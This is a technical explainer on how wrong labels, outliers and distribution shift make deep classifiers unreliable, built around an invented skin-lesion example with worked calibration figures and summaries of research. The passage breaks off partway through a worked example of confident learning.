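# Wrong labels, outliers and distribution shift: how each makes a deep model unreliable, and what helps against which

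## Three kinds of faulty data and what makes a prediction unreliable

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on examples labeled with a class, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The trained model can still give wrong answers, or assign them far too high a probability, because of problems in the data. Three such problems are wrong labels, outliers (examples that belong to none of the classes) and distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on).

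In an invented example, doctors at Hospital A have given each of 10,000 photographs of skin one of ten diagnoses: melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), atypical mole, common mole, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, seborrhoeic keratosis, eczema, psoriasis, acne and rosacea. A thousand of the photographs show melanomas. Hospital B, in another city, then runs a classifier trained on these photographs on its own patients.

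### From a photograph to a probability

The network turns a photograph x into a vector of numbers, its representation, and a last layer turns that vector into ten scores z, one per diagnosis. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The diagnosis with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence.

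Training lowers a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, reduces the average loss over all 10,000 photographs.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that the expected value of this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true class frequencies for each input. If 70% of patients whose lesions look like x have melanoma, the best output is 0.7. This is why a model's confidence can be meaningful, and why it depends so heavily on where the data came from.

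P(x, y) is the joint distribution of photographs x and true diagnoses y at hospital A, and Q(x, y) is the corresponding distribution at hospital B. A wrong label is a recorded label ỹ that differs from y when y is on the list of ten. An outlier is a photograph whose true class is not on the list. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines shift as Q(x, y) ≠ P(x, y).

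### Wrong labels

Suppose that 180 of hospital A's 1,000 melanomas are labeled with some other diagnosis. It matters which 180 are mislabeled and which labels they received. The usual way to record label errors is a transition matrix T, whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i has label j.

If the errors are spread evenly, each of the nine other diagnoses, including acne, receives 20 of the mislabelled melanomas. This is symmetric noise: with a noise rate τ and c classes, T(i, i) = 1 − τ and every other entry in the row is τ/(c − 1). But doctors do not often mistake a melanoma for acne, so it is more likely that most or all of the 180 are labelled atypical mole. This is confusable-class noise, also known as asymmetric noise. The errors may also depend on picture quality, with half the labels wrong among 300 blurred photographs and only 30 wrong among 700 sharp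 ones. This is instance-dependent noise, and no single matrix describes it, because the chance of an error depends on x as well as on the class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines all three formally. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) uses a different classification from older statistical work: noise "completely at random" depends on nothing, noise "at random" depends only on the true class, and noise "not at random" depends on the features too.

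The matrix shows what a model learns if it fits the recorded labels as well as possible:

p(ỹ = j | x) = Σ_i T(i, j) p(y = i | x)

Consider a melanoma that any expert would recognise. If all 180 errors are labelled atypical mole, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of 0.82 for melanoma and 0.18 for atypical mole. If the errors are spread evenly over the other diagnoses (symmetric noise), melanoma still gets 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02. At a noise rate of 60%, melanoma still leads under symmetric noise, with 0.40 against about 0.07 for each other diagnosis. But if every error is labelled atypical mole, that diagnosis gets 0.60 and melanoma gets 0.40, so the model is wrong on every clear melanoma. A network can also memorise individual wrong labels, which does further damage.

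Label errors close to the border between classes can also make a worse model look better when the validation data contains such errors too. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* describes a 2020 experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in which 35% of the labels were wrong in both the training and validation data and the test set was clean. With evenly spread errors, the network scored 58% on validation and 89% on the test. With errors that depended on each picture's features, it scored 83% on validation but only 76% on the test.

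Wrong labels are common in real data sets, for which Song and colleagues cite reported error rates of 8.0% to 38.5%. Frénay and Kabán list the causes as too little information in the record, mistakes by experts, subjective categories, and data entry errors. They cite estimates that data entry errors affect around five percent of entries in real databases.

### Outliers

A patient at hospital A had scabies, a mite infestation, and somebody labelled the photograph as eczema. Switching to another of the ten diagnoses cannot correct the label, because scabies is not among them, and the transition matrix has no row for it. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, call this kind of error open-set noise. Their example is a leopard labelled "cat" when "leopard" is not on the list of labels. A dog labelled "cat" is closed-set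 noise if "dog" is on the list.

Outliers also appear when the model is in use. Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the ten diagnoses, so a scabies photograph at hospital B gets one of them even though scabies is not on the list. The premise behind this is that no classes exist beyond those in the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that cleaning a training set means searching a complete collection for members that differ from the majority, while a detector in use has to judge each new input against the training distribution.

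It also matters how far an outlier is from the ordinary data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for outlier detectors, counts an outlier as near if only its class is new and as far if its visual style is also plainly different. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it uses the hundred other classes of CIFAR-100 as near outliers and handwritten digits as far ones. In the skin example, scabies is near and a photographed referral letter is far. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a harder case, the "adjacent" outlier, which shares nearly all its features with ordinary data, such as the same face with a different expression. In the skin example, this would be a photograph of a forearm with scabies when the ordinary data includes the same forearm with eczema a year earlier.

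Near outliers can be common in a clinic. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, worked with 14,427 real cases of skin disease. Earlier work had shown that 26 common conditions covered about 80% of the cases in such data. The remaining cases were spread over many rarer conditions, 199 of them in this data set, some with a single case. Guha Roy and colleagues note that most earlier detection work in dermatology had dealt with the easier far outliers, which were pictures of something other than skin or pictures of poor quality.

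A rare example is correctly labelled and belongs to a class on the list, but is easily mistaken for an error because it looks very different from the rest of its class. Some melanomas, for instance, have almost no pigment and look like a pink bump, and the model needs photographs of them labelled "melanoma". Whether a photograph is a rare example or an outlier depends on the list of classes. Guha Roy and colleagues treated their 199 conditions as outliers because they had chosen a list of 26. On a longer list, the same photographs would have been rare examples.

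### Distribution shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. The formulas in the table follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

| Kind | Training → use | At hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) P(y given x) → Q(x) P(y given x) | Nurses take the pictures with a phone under yellow light |
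| Label shift | P(y) P(x given y) → Q(y) P(x given y) | A cancer referral centre sees many more melanomas |
| Concept shift | P(x) P(y given x) → P(x) Q(y given x) | Pathologists record as melanoma some borderline lesions that hospital A records as atypical moles |
| Subpopulation shift | Σ α_g P_g → Σ β_g P_g | A much larger share of patients have dark skin |

Label shift can change the most likely diagnosis for an image even when each condition looks the same as before. Suppose a lesion's appearance is four times as likely in a melanoma as in an atypical mole, and that these are the only two possible diagnoses. If hospital A sees one melanoma for every nine atypical moles, the odds are 4 to 9 and the correct probability of melanoma is 31%. If hospital B sees one for every three, the odds are 4 to 3 and the correct probability is 57%.

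In the last row of the table, g stands for a group of patients, and the weights α and β are its shares in training and in use. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) form groups from the class and some attribute, and distinguish four basic types of shift. An attribute can be scarce in training, a class can be scarce, or an attribute can be missing altogether, as when hospital A has no photographs of dark skin. The fourth type is a spurious correlation, for example if hospital A's doctors put a ruler beside 80% of melanomas and 5% of everything else. A ruler then appears in 1,250 of the 10,000 photographs, 800 of them melanomas, so the probability of melanoma is 64% when there is a ruler, compared with 10% overall. If hospital B puts a ruler beside every lesion, the ruler no longer helps to identify melanoma, and the model raises false alarms. Good overall accuracy can hide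 failures on particular groups. In CheXpert, one of the chest X-ray collections in their benchmark, the smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images.

Papers define covariate shift and label shift differently, so it is best to check the definitions before comparing results. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") for those where the label causes the inputs. They put medical diagnosis in the second group, since a disease produces its symptoms. By their rule, hospital B's phone camera would not count as covariate shift. It does count by the formulas in the table, which are more useful in practice. The use of "label shift" is even more confusing, since Yang, Zhou and colleagues use it for the appearance of new classes, which would count as outliers under the table's definitions.

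### Faults in a data set, and a mismatch between two

Wrong labels and outliers in training are faults of a single data set, whereas distribution shift is a difference between two data sets. A dermatologist can check the photographs from hospital A and find a wrong label, or an outlier such as a case of scabies, without any data from hospital B. Shift can't be found by looking at one photograph. A flawless training set can differ greatly from the data at one hospital and not at all from the data at its neighbour, and cleaning the training set does not remove that difference.

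Some images have no single right label, so it isn't always clear whether a label is wrong. If three of five dermatologists say melanoma, two say atypical mole, and nobody takes a biopsy, it is hard to call "atypical mole" wrong. Pavlovic (2025) points out in *Understanding Model Calibration* that annotators can have justified disagreements that can't be resolved. Many researchers now keep the votes as a soft label, here 0.6 for melanoma and 0.4 for atypical mole, instead of using only the majority label.

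An outlier in training can be an ordinary case in use. Hospital A may have rightly removed its only three scabies photographs from the training set, while hospital B sees scabies every week. Removing them made the data cleaner, but to handle hospital B's patients the model still needs either an eleventh class for scabies or a detector for conditions outside its ten classes. It is also not always clear what counts as a new class. One doctor may consider an unusual subtype of psoriasis a rare example of the disease, while another considers it a near outlier. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds that the scope of "semantic shift", the usual criterion for a new class, is poorly defined.

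It is also not always possible to tell from the data alone which shift has occurred. Suppose hospital B sends unlabelled photographs with an excess of dark, irregular lesions. It may have a higher share of melanomas, or the same share and more moles that look alarming. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, in its setting, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge or a labelled sample.

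Wrong labels can look like a shift. Because 180 melanomas were labeled as something else, hospital A's records show 820 melanomas in 10,000, or 8.2%. If hospital B labels carefully and finds 10%, there appears to be a label shift between the hospitals, although the true share is 10% at both.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the plain version: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of predictions n_m:

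ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here is the calculation for 1,000 new photographs from hospital A, with invented numbers:

| Confidence | Photographs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

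The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.092. The model is overconfident throughout, and most of the error comes from the predictions a doctor would be least likely to check.

ECE is a crude measure. Its value depends on the bins. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions in five bins and gets 0.104, but the same predictions in ten bins give about 0.176. ECE also uses only the highest probability in each prediction. A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 40% of the photographs show common moles, a model that always answers "common mole" with confidence 0.4 has an ECE of zero and misses every melanoma.

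Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one but far more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families of networks both accurate and well calibrated, so higher accuracy does not always bring overconfidence. But calibration depends on the data distribution, so a low expected calibration error (ECE) at one hospital is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated at another. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a well-known test that corrupts the test images at five levels of severity. ECE rose with severity for several methods of estimating uncertainty, and rose least for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

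The common measure for outlier detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random outlier above a random ordinary input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A detector with an AUROC of 90% on scabies scores a random scabies photograph above a random ordinary one nine times in ten. AUROC does not depend on the threshold the hospital later chooses for an alarm.

### The order of work

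Someone with an unreliable classifier should audit the labels first, because every later measurement depends on them. If one in ten of the labels used for checking is wrong at random, a model that is right 99% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99, will appear to be right about 89% of the time and so look overconfident when it is not. The next step is to look for foreign examples, since an auditor with only ten diagnoses to choose from will otherwise assign one of them to a case of scabies. The training data can then be compared with data from use, and any remaining difference is more likely to be real. The last step is to check the model's confidence, which requires correctly labelled photographs from hospital B.

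## Judging what wrong labels do to a model

Wrong labels do much of their damage late in training. A network trained on partly mislabelled data usually gets better at predicting the true labels at first, even for the mislabelled examples, and then gets worse as it fits the wrong labels. Its accuracy and confidence both depend on how many of them it has fitted. Of two models trained on the same mislabelled photographs, one can end up underconfident and the other overconfident.

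### Early learning and memorisation

An ordinary network can fit meaningless labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in an image collection with a random one without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and quickly once they had started. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks again fitted every training label, but their error on new pictures approached 90%, the error of guessing among ten classes, as the random share approached 100%. Zero training error is therefore no sign that the labels are right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that networks that can fit pure noise are not restricted to simple functions, so no such restriction can explain why they do well on natural data.

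A network usually takes longer to fit wrong labels than to learn the pattern. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later its predictions for them switched to the wrong labels.

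The cause is how strongly each example pushes the network's scores. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes the score of class k by y_k − p_k, where p_k is the current probability of the class and y_k is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 melanomas at hospital A have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine diagnoses, and that the network cannot yet tell one melanoma from another.

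1. At the start, each diagnosis has a probability of about 0.1. Each of the 600 correct photographs pushes the melanoma score up by 0.9, and each of the 400 wrong ones pushes it down by 0.1. That makes 540 up against 40 down, so the network learns what melanomas look like.
2. As the melanoma probability rises, the push from each correct photograph shrinks and the push from each wrong one grows. At a probability of 0.6 the two sides cancel, with 240 up and 240 down. The features that melanomas share can't lower the loss any further.
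3. The loss is still about 1.55 per photograph at this point. The network can reduce it only by using features that distinguish one photograph from the next, such as a stray hair or a reflection, to tie each wrong label to its own picture. If training continues for long enough, the loss goes to zero.

Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a much simpler model, a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points after some of the labels have been replaced at random. Early updates move the classifier towards the correct boundary, and it predicts the true labels of more of the mislabelled points. Eventually it reproduces every wrong label. The proof requires tight clouds and a number of dimensions not far below the number of examples. The classifier needs that many dimensions because it memorises wrong labels along directions unrelated to the true boundary. Liu and colleagues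 also showed that labels influence the training of deep networks through the same term, p − y, but their evidence that the two phases occur there is experimental.

A network can sometimes fit wrong labels before right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic with planted wrong answers, computing every update from the whole training set, where most engineers would use a small random batch. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to the wrong examples being few, so that each benefits more from an update. They report the same effect on handwritten digits, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after the first pass over the data was 10.9% on the mislabelled digits, about the rate of guessing, and 2.9% on the correctly labelled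 ones. After the second pass, it was 6.5% on the mislabelled digits and 46.3% on the correctly labelled ones. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. Early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises wrong labels, relies on the network fitting the right labels first.

### Underconfident or overconfident

The model's probabilities differ greatly between the two phases. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a model that matches the frequencies of the recorded labels assigns a clear photograph of melanoma a probability of 0.6 for melanoma and about 0.044 for each of the other nine diagnoses. Its top choice is nearly always right. A model that has memorised its training labels assigns its top choice a probability of 1.0. In the worst case, its top choice for a new photograph is no more reliable than a randomly drawn noisy label, so it is right about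 60% of the time.

| Ten classes, 40% symmetric noise | Matches label frequencies | Has memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recorded training labels | 60% | 100% |
| Confidence on a clear new photograph | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on new photographs, true labels | nearly 100% | about 60% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the same in both columns because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an engineer cannot tell from the ECE alone whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) derived both extremes for plain training in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*. In the memorised extreme, confidence is 1 everywhere, so the ECE is one minus the accuracy.

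Their derivation of the memorised extreme assumes that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, so the model has a stored label for every photograph it will be given. Real models are given new inputs and often do much better than this extreme. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on addition problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still solved nearly all new sums. So memorising a few wrong labels need not spoil predictions on new inputs, and the +0.4 in the table is better read as a limiting case than as a forecast.

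Label errors in a check set can make a sound model look overconfident or hide underconfidence. On a set with the same 40% noise, the frequency-matching model agrees with 60% of the labels at a confidence of 0.6, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The memorising model would agree with only about 38% of the labels at a confidence of 1.0, because its errors and those in the check set rarely coincide. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number to raise or lower confidence, can help in either case, but correct labels are needed to tell whether confidence should go up or down.

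How often the model agrees with its training labels is an easier first clue. If an audit suggests that 40% of the labels are wrong and the model agrees with 99% of all the labels, it has memorised wrong ones. If it agrees with about 60%, it probably has not.

### Where in the network the damage sits

Engineers often reuse a trained network for another task, so it matters whether wrong labels damage the network's internal representation or only its final classification step. In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 classes of small ImageNet photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the output of each of the network's four blocks of layers to recognise 25 new classes. If the probe does well, the block's output is still useful for telling pictures apart.

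In most conditions the wrong labels lowered the probe's accuracy only on the last block. The outputs of the earlier blocks were as good as without noise, even in a network that had fitted the wrong labels. The exception was 80% uniform noise, which damaged every block. The memorising network had trained with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, so plain training may give somewhat worse results.

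In the same study, Ortego and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture drove each prediction, which gives some indication of how a network fits a wrong label. When a picture of candles on a lamp was labelled "lobster", the network used the whole lamp, although the true class would have needed only the candles. In other pictures it ignored characteristic parts of the true object.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured the conflict between correctly and wrongly labelled examples. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random wrong labels and compared the gradients, the vectors that determine each update of the weights. The gradient from the mislabelled pictures was about as large as the gradient from all the correct ones together, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for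 exactly opposite vectors, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was memorising. Much of the correct pictures' gradient therefore went into cancelling the gradient from the mislabelled ones.

Maini and colleagues found that networks spread memorised examples over several layers, whereas many researchers had believed that the last layers store them. They reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still predicted the wrong labels for nearly all the mislabelled pictures, even though the layer had been retrained without them. Within the layers, memorisation was concentrated in a few units. Switching off about five neurons or channels was often enough to change the prediction on a memorised example, while a correctly labelled example needed about three times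 as many.

This is compatible with the linear probe results because Ortego and colleagues asked which blocks remain useful for new classes, whereas Maini and colleagues asked which weights the network needs to reproduce a wrong label. The early layers of a network trained on moderately noisy labels are probably worth keeping, but retraining the last layer on clean data is unlikely to erase what the network has memorised.

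Pre-training a network on completely random labels can help it learn a real task afterwards. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) explains this by showing that the weights line up with the main directions in which the pictures vary, which the labels do not affect. In some of the experiments, though, such pre-training did harm.

In arithmetic the right answer is always known, so researchers can look for the true rule inside a network that gives wrong answers. Du and colleagues used 40,000 four-digit additions and planted wrong sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the right answer is 5485). They tracked the first digit of the answer. By training step 4,000 the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the planted digits.

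After the switch, the correct answers were still inside the model. Du and colleagues decoded the intermediate output of each layer as though it were the final one. At the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the planted wrong digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. Results on a second task, with questions about invented people ("Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"), suggest that memorising the wrong answers depends on the model's reasoning. When the researchers removed the intermediate person, Adam's mentor, from the model's internal representation, the model also got worse at recalling the planted wrong answers.

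Liu and Lu found the rule under far heavier noise. Their networks learned addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero at 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Networks trained on clean data solve this task with periodic, wave-like weights, so Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even at 80% noise. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut recall of the wrong training answers from 100% to 36.8%.

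The filter works because mathematicians know what the solution to modular addition looks like, but nobody knows the corresponding structure for melanomas. When Liu and Lu instead picked out useful neurons by a measure of strength that assumes nothing about the task, the improvement was much smaller. Both arithmetic studies also trained tiny models from scratch, so their results may not carry over to large chat models fine-tuned on partly wrong answers.

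### How many wrong labels, and of which kind

For examples whose true class is clear, the true class remains the most likely label until the noise rate reaches a threshold. With symmetric noise among c classes, that threshold is (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, it is 50%. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derived these thresholds and found them again in small networks trained on synthetic points. Noise that depends on the example had no such safe range. In their worst case, the wrong labels fell on the most typical members of each class, far from the border with other classes, and accuracy dropped significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

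For ambiguous cases, a much lower rate of wrong labels is enough to change which label is most common. At hospital A, 18% of melanomas carry the label atypical mole. Among lesions that are melanomas 55% of the time and atypical moles 45% of the time, about 45% will be labelled melanoma and 55% atypical mole, so a model that fits the labels perfectly will choose atypical mole. The same happens to every lesion with a true melanoma probability between 50% and 61%. Feng and colleagues proved that the accuracy a perfectly fitted model loses to label noise comes entirely from inputs where the noise changes which class is most common. The damage from confusable-class noise therefore depends on how much the classes overlap as well as on the noise rate.

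The Fashion-MNIST experiment in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* covers a wide range of rates. The figures are accuracies on the clean test set:

| Wrong labels | Symmetric | Confusable-class | Dependent on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 67% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 43% |

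Symmetric noise hardly matters until very high rates. Confusable-class noise is almost as harmless up to 45%, but accuracy collapses between 55% and 65%, about where the wrong class starts to outnumber the true one. Picture-dependent noise lowers accuracy steadily from the start, and more data did not fix this. At a noise rate of 35%, training on the full dataset instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under symmetric noise, but under picture-dependent noise accuracy went from 77% to 76%.

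Noise rates in benchmark tables are not always comparable, because the noise may be applied to only some classes. Ortego and colleagues report that plain training on CIFAR-10 reached 93.9% accuracy with clean labels, 83.3% with 40% symmetric noise and 88.2% with 40% confusable-class noise. They applied the confusable-class noise to only four of the ten classes (trucks became cars and cats became dogs, for instance), so about 16% of all labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, where they relabelled pictures from every class, confusable-class noise did more harm. At a 40% rate, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 46.6% with confusable-class noise and to 51.4% with symmetric noise. They also note that many methods lose substantially more accuracy on CIFAR by the end of training, so a model trained for longer may do worse than these figures.

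The number of correct examples matters at least as much as the percentage of wrong ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels of a data set and added randomly labelled examples. With ten random labels for each correct one, a 101-layer network still reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On average, 2 labels in 11 (18%) were correct, because one random label in ten is right by chance. Ortego and colleagues' experiment with 80% symmetric noise had a similar share of correct labels (20%), but plain training reached only 43.7% accuracy. They had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which left about 10,000 correctly labelled pictures out of 50,000.

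Rolnick and colleagues also benefited from using a deeper network and choosing the best learning rate for each noise level. They showed the network each picture many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, which might have let it pick out the most frequent label. When they used fresh pictures for the random labels in a test on handwritten digits, the results were essentially the same.

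Rolnick and colleagues also estimated that, to reach 90% accuracy on handwritten digits, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Random errors push in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving a weak but consistent signal from the correct labels. When the researchers skewed the errors towards easily confused digits, accuracy barely changed as long as the correct label stayed the most common by a small margin. These errors probably did so little harm because digits are rarely ambiguous.

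### Noisy examples or fewer examples

Many companies now fine-tune a pre-trained model on a few thousand examples that a large language model has written and labelled. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong labels affect such a model at Intel. Their model, Laya, reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and assigns each option a probability. They trained it on 2,818 examples after corrupting some of the labels, and tested it on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged. For confusable-class noise, they changed each chosen label to the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose.

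| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Change | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 points | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 points | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 points | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable-class | 79.4% | −7.4 points | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

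Confusable-class noise reduced accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric noise at the same rate. Each noisy row of the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For 10% symmetric noise, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. The gap between the two kinds of noise may also be somewhat too large, because Khan and Misri chose the tempting options by looking at how the clean models behaved on the test rows.

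Label noise turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one. At 10% symmetric noise, the ECE was slightly lower than with clean labels, although the model had gone from 6.6 points overconfident to 4.6 points underconfident. At 40% noise, mean confidence was about 54%, close to the 60% of a model that matches the label frequencies.

That is consistent with a model that had not yet memorised its wrong labels, and training lasted only about 160 updates. But Khan and Misri did not measure how well the model fitted those labels. The training software also set the model's temperature on a subset of the training rows, which contained the same share of wrong labels. This alone would lower the confidence, and no run separates the two causes.

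Pre-training seems to have helped. A simple classifier based on word and character counts, trained on the same corrupted rows, lost 6.9 points at 20% symmetric noise and 19.5 points at 40%, about twice as much as Laya.

The study also allows a comparison between keeping noisy rows and training on fewer clean ones. With 20% symmetric noise, all 2,818 rows gave 83.5%, while half as many clean rows gave 84.8%, averaged over two runs. With 20% confusable-class noise, the full set gave 79.4%, about the same as 564 clean rows (79.8%). The wrong rows made the model worse than it would have been without them. Removing all 548 would have left 2,270 correct rows, and Khan and Misri got 87.0% from only 2,108 clean ones. Reliably identifying and deleting the wrong rows would therefore have recovered nearly all of the loss.

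Khan and Misri then estimated how noisy their original labels were by having a second language model, from a different family, label the test rows. It disagreed with the recorded label on 3.5% of them. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the disputed rows and on 12.2% of the rest. The noise experiments suggest that a 3.5% error rate would mean a loss of about 0.1 points if the errors are symmetric and 1.3 points if they are confusable. The disagreements leaned somewhat towards the confusable options, but this is based on only 33 disagreements on the questions with named options.

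A single language model wrote both the training and the test rows, so these accuracies are probably higher than they would be on real messages. Human annotators make errors that depend on the individual example, and neither type of planted noise imitates those. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, such errors did the most damage at every rate up to 55%.

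## Finding the wrong labels

The damage from wrong labels depends on how many there are and how the errors arose, so the first step is to estimate both. Experts can do this by relabelling a random sample. Software can then rank the remaining examples by how suspicious their labels look.

### A random sample

Suppose hospital A draws 400 of its 10,000 photographs at random, and two dermatologists diagnose each one without seeing the recorded label. They find that 32 labels, or 8%, are wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 11%, so the full set probably contains between 600 and 1,100 wrong labels. A sample four times as large would halve the width of the interval.

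The sample has to be random, because photographs that somebody has already queried would give too high an error rate. Even a random sample of 400 gives little information about any single diagnosis. Only about 40 will be melanomas, and if 7 of those have wrong labels, the interval for melanoma runs from 9% to 32%. A hospital that cares most about melanoma should check extra photographs recorded as melanoma or atypical mole. Each error is also worth examining, because if most are melanomas recorded as atypical moles, the hospital has confusable-class noise, which some detectors handle badly.

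An audit shows why it helps to sort errors by cause. Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Ostracods*, checked 14,320 microscope images of ostracods, which are tiny crustaceans, and had at least two experts discuss the doubtful ones. They found 795 faulty images, or about 5.6%. Only 320 of these, about 2.2% of all the images, had a wrong label in the strict sense, which the experts could correct. The experts deleted the other 475, mostly because the shell was broken or the photograph was too poor to identify. Some labels named a genus that existed in the records only because of a typing error.

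### Confident learning

An audit of 400 photographs leaves 9,600 unchecked. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled from earlier ideas, uses a classifier's own probabilities to decide which of them to check. It works as follows:

1. The engineer splits the data into parts, four in Northcutt and colleagues' experiments, and trains a model on all but one. That model predicts the remaining part. After a round for each part, every photograph has probabilities from a model that never saw its label and so cannot have memorised it.
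2. Each diagnosis gets a threshold, which is the average probability of that diagnosis among the photographs recorded with it.
3. The likely diagnosis of a photograph is the one whose probability reaches its own threshold. If several do, the highest probability wins. If none does, the photograph stays out of the count.
4. A table counts the photographs by recorded label and likely diagnosis. Those in the cells where the two differ are the suspected errors.

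Here are eight invented photographs and only two diagnoses:

| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of melanoma | Probability of atypical mole | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melanoma | 0.90 | 0.10 | Melanoma |
| 2 | Melanoma | 0.85 | 0.15 | Melanoma |
| 3 | Melanoma | 0.45 | 0.55 | None |
| 4 | Melanoma | 0.20 | 0.80 | Atypical mole |
| 5 | Atypical mole | 0.05 | 0.95 | Atypical mole |
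| 6 | Atypical mole | 0.10 | 0.90 | Atypical mole |
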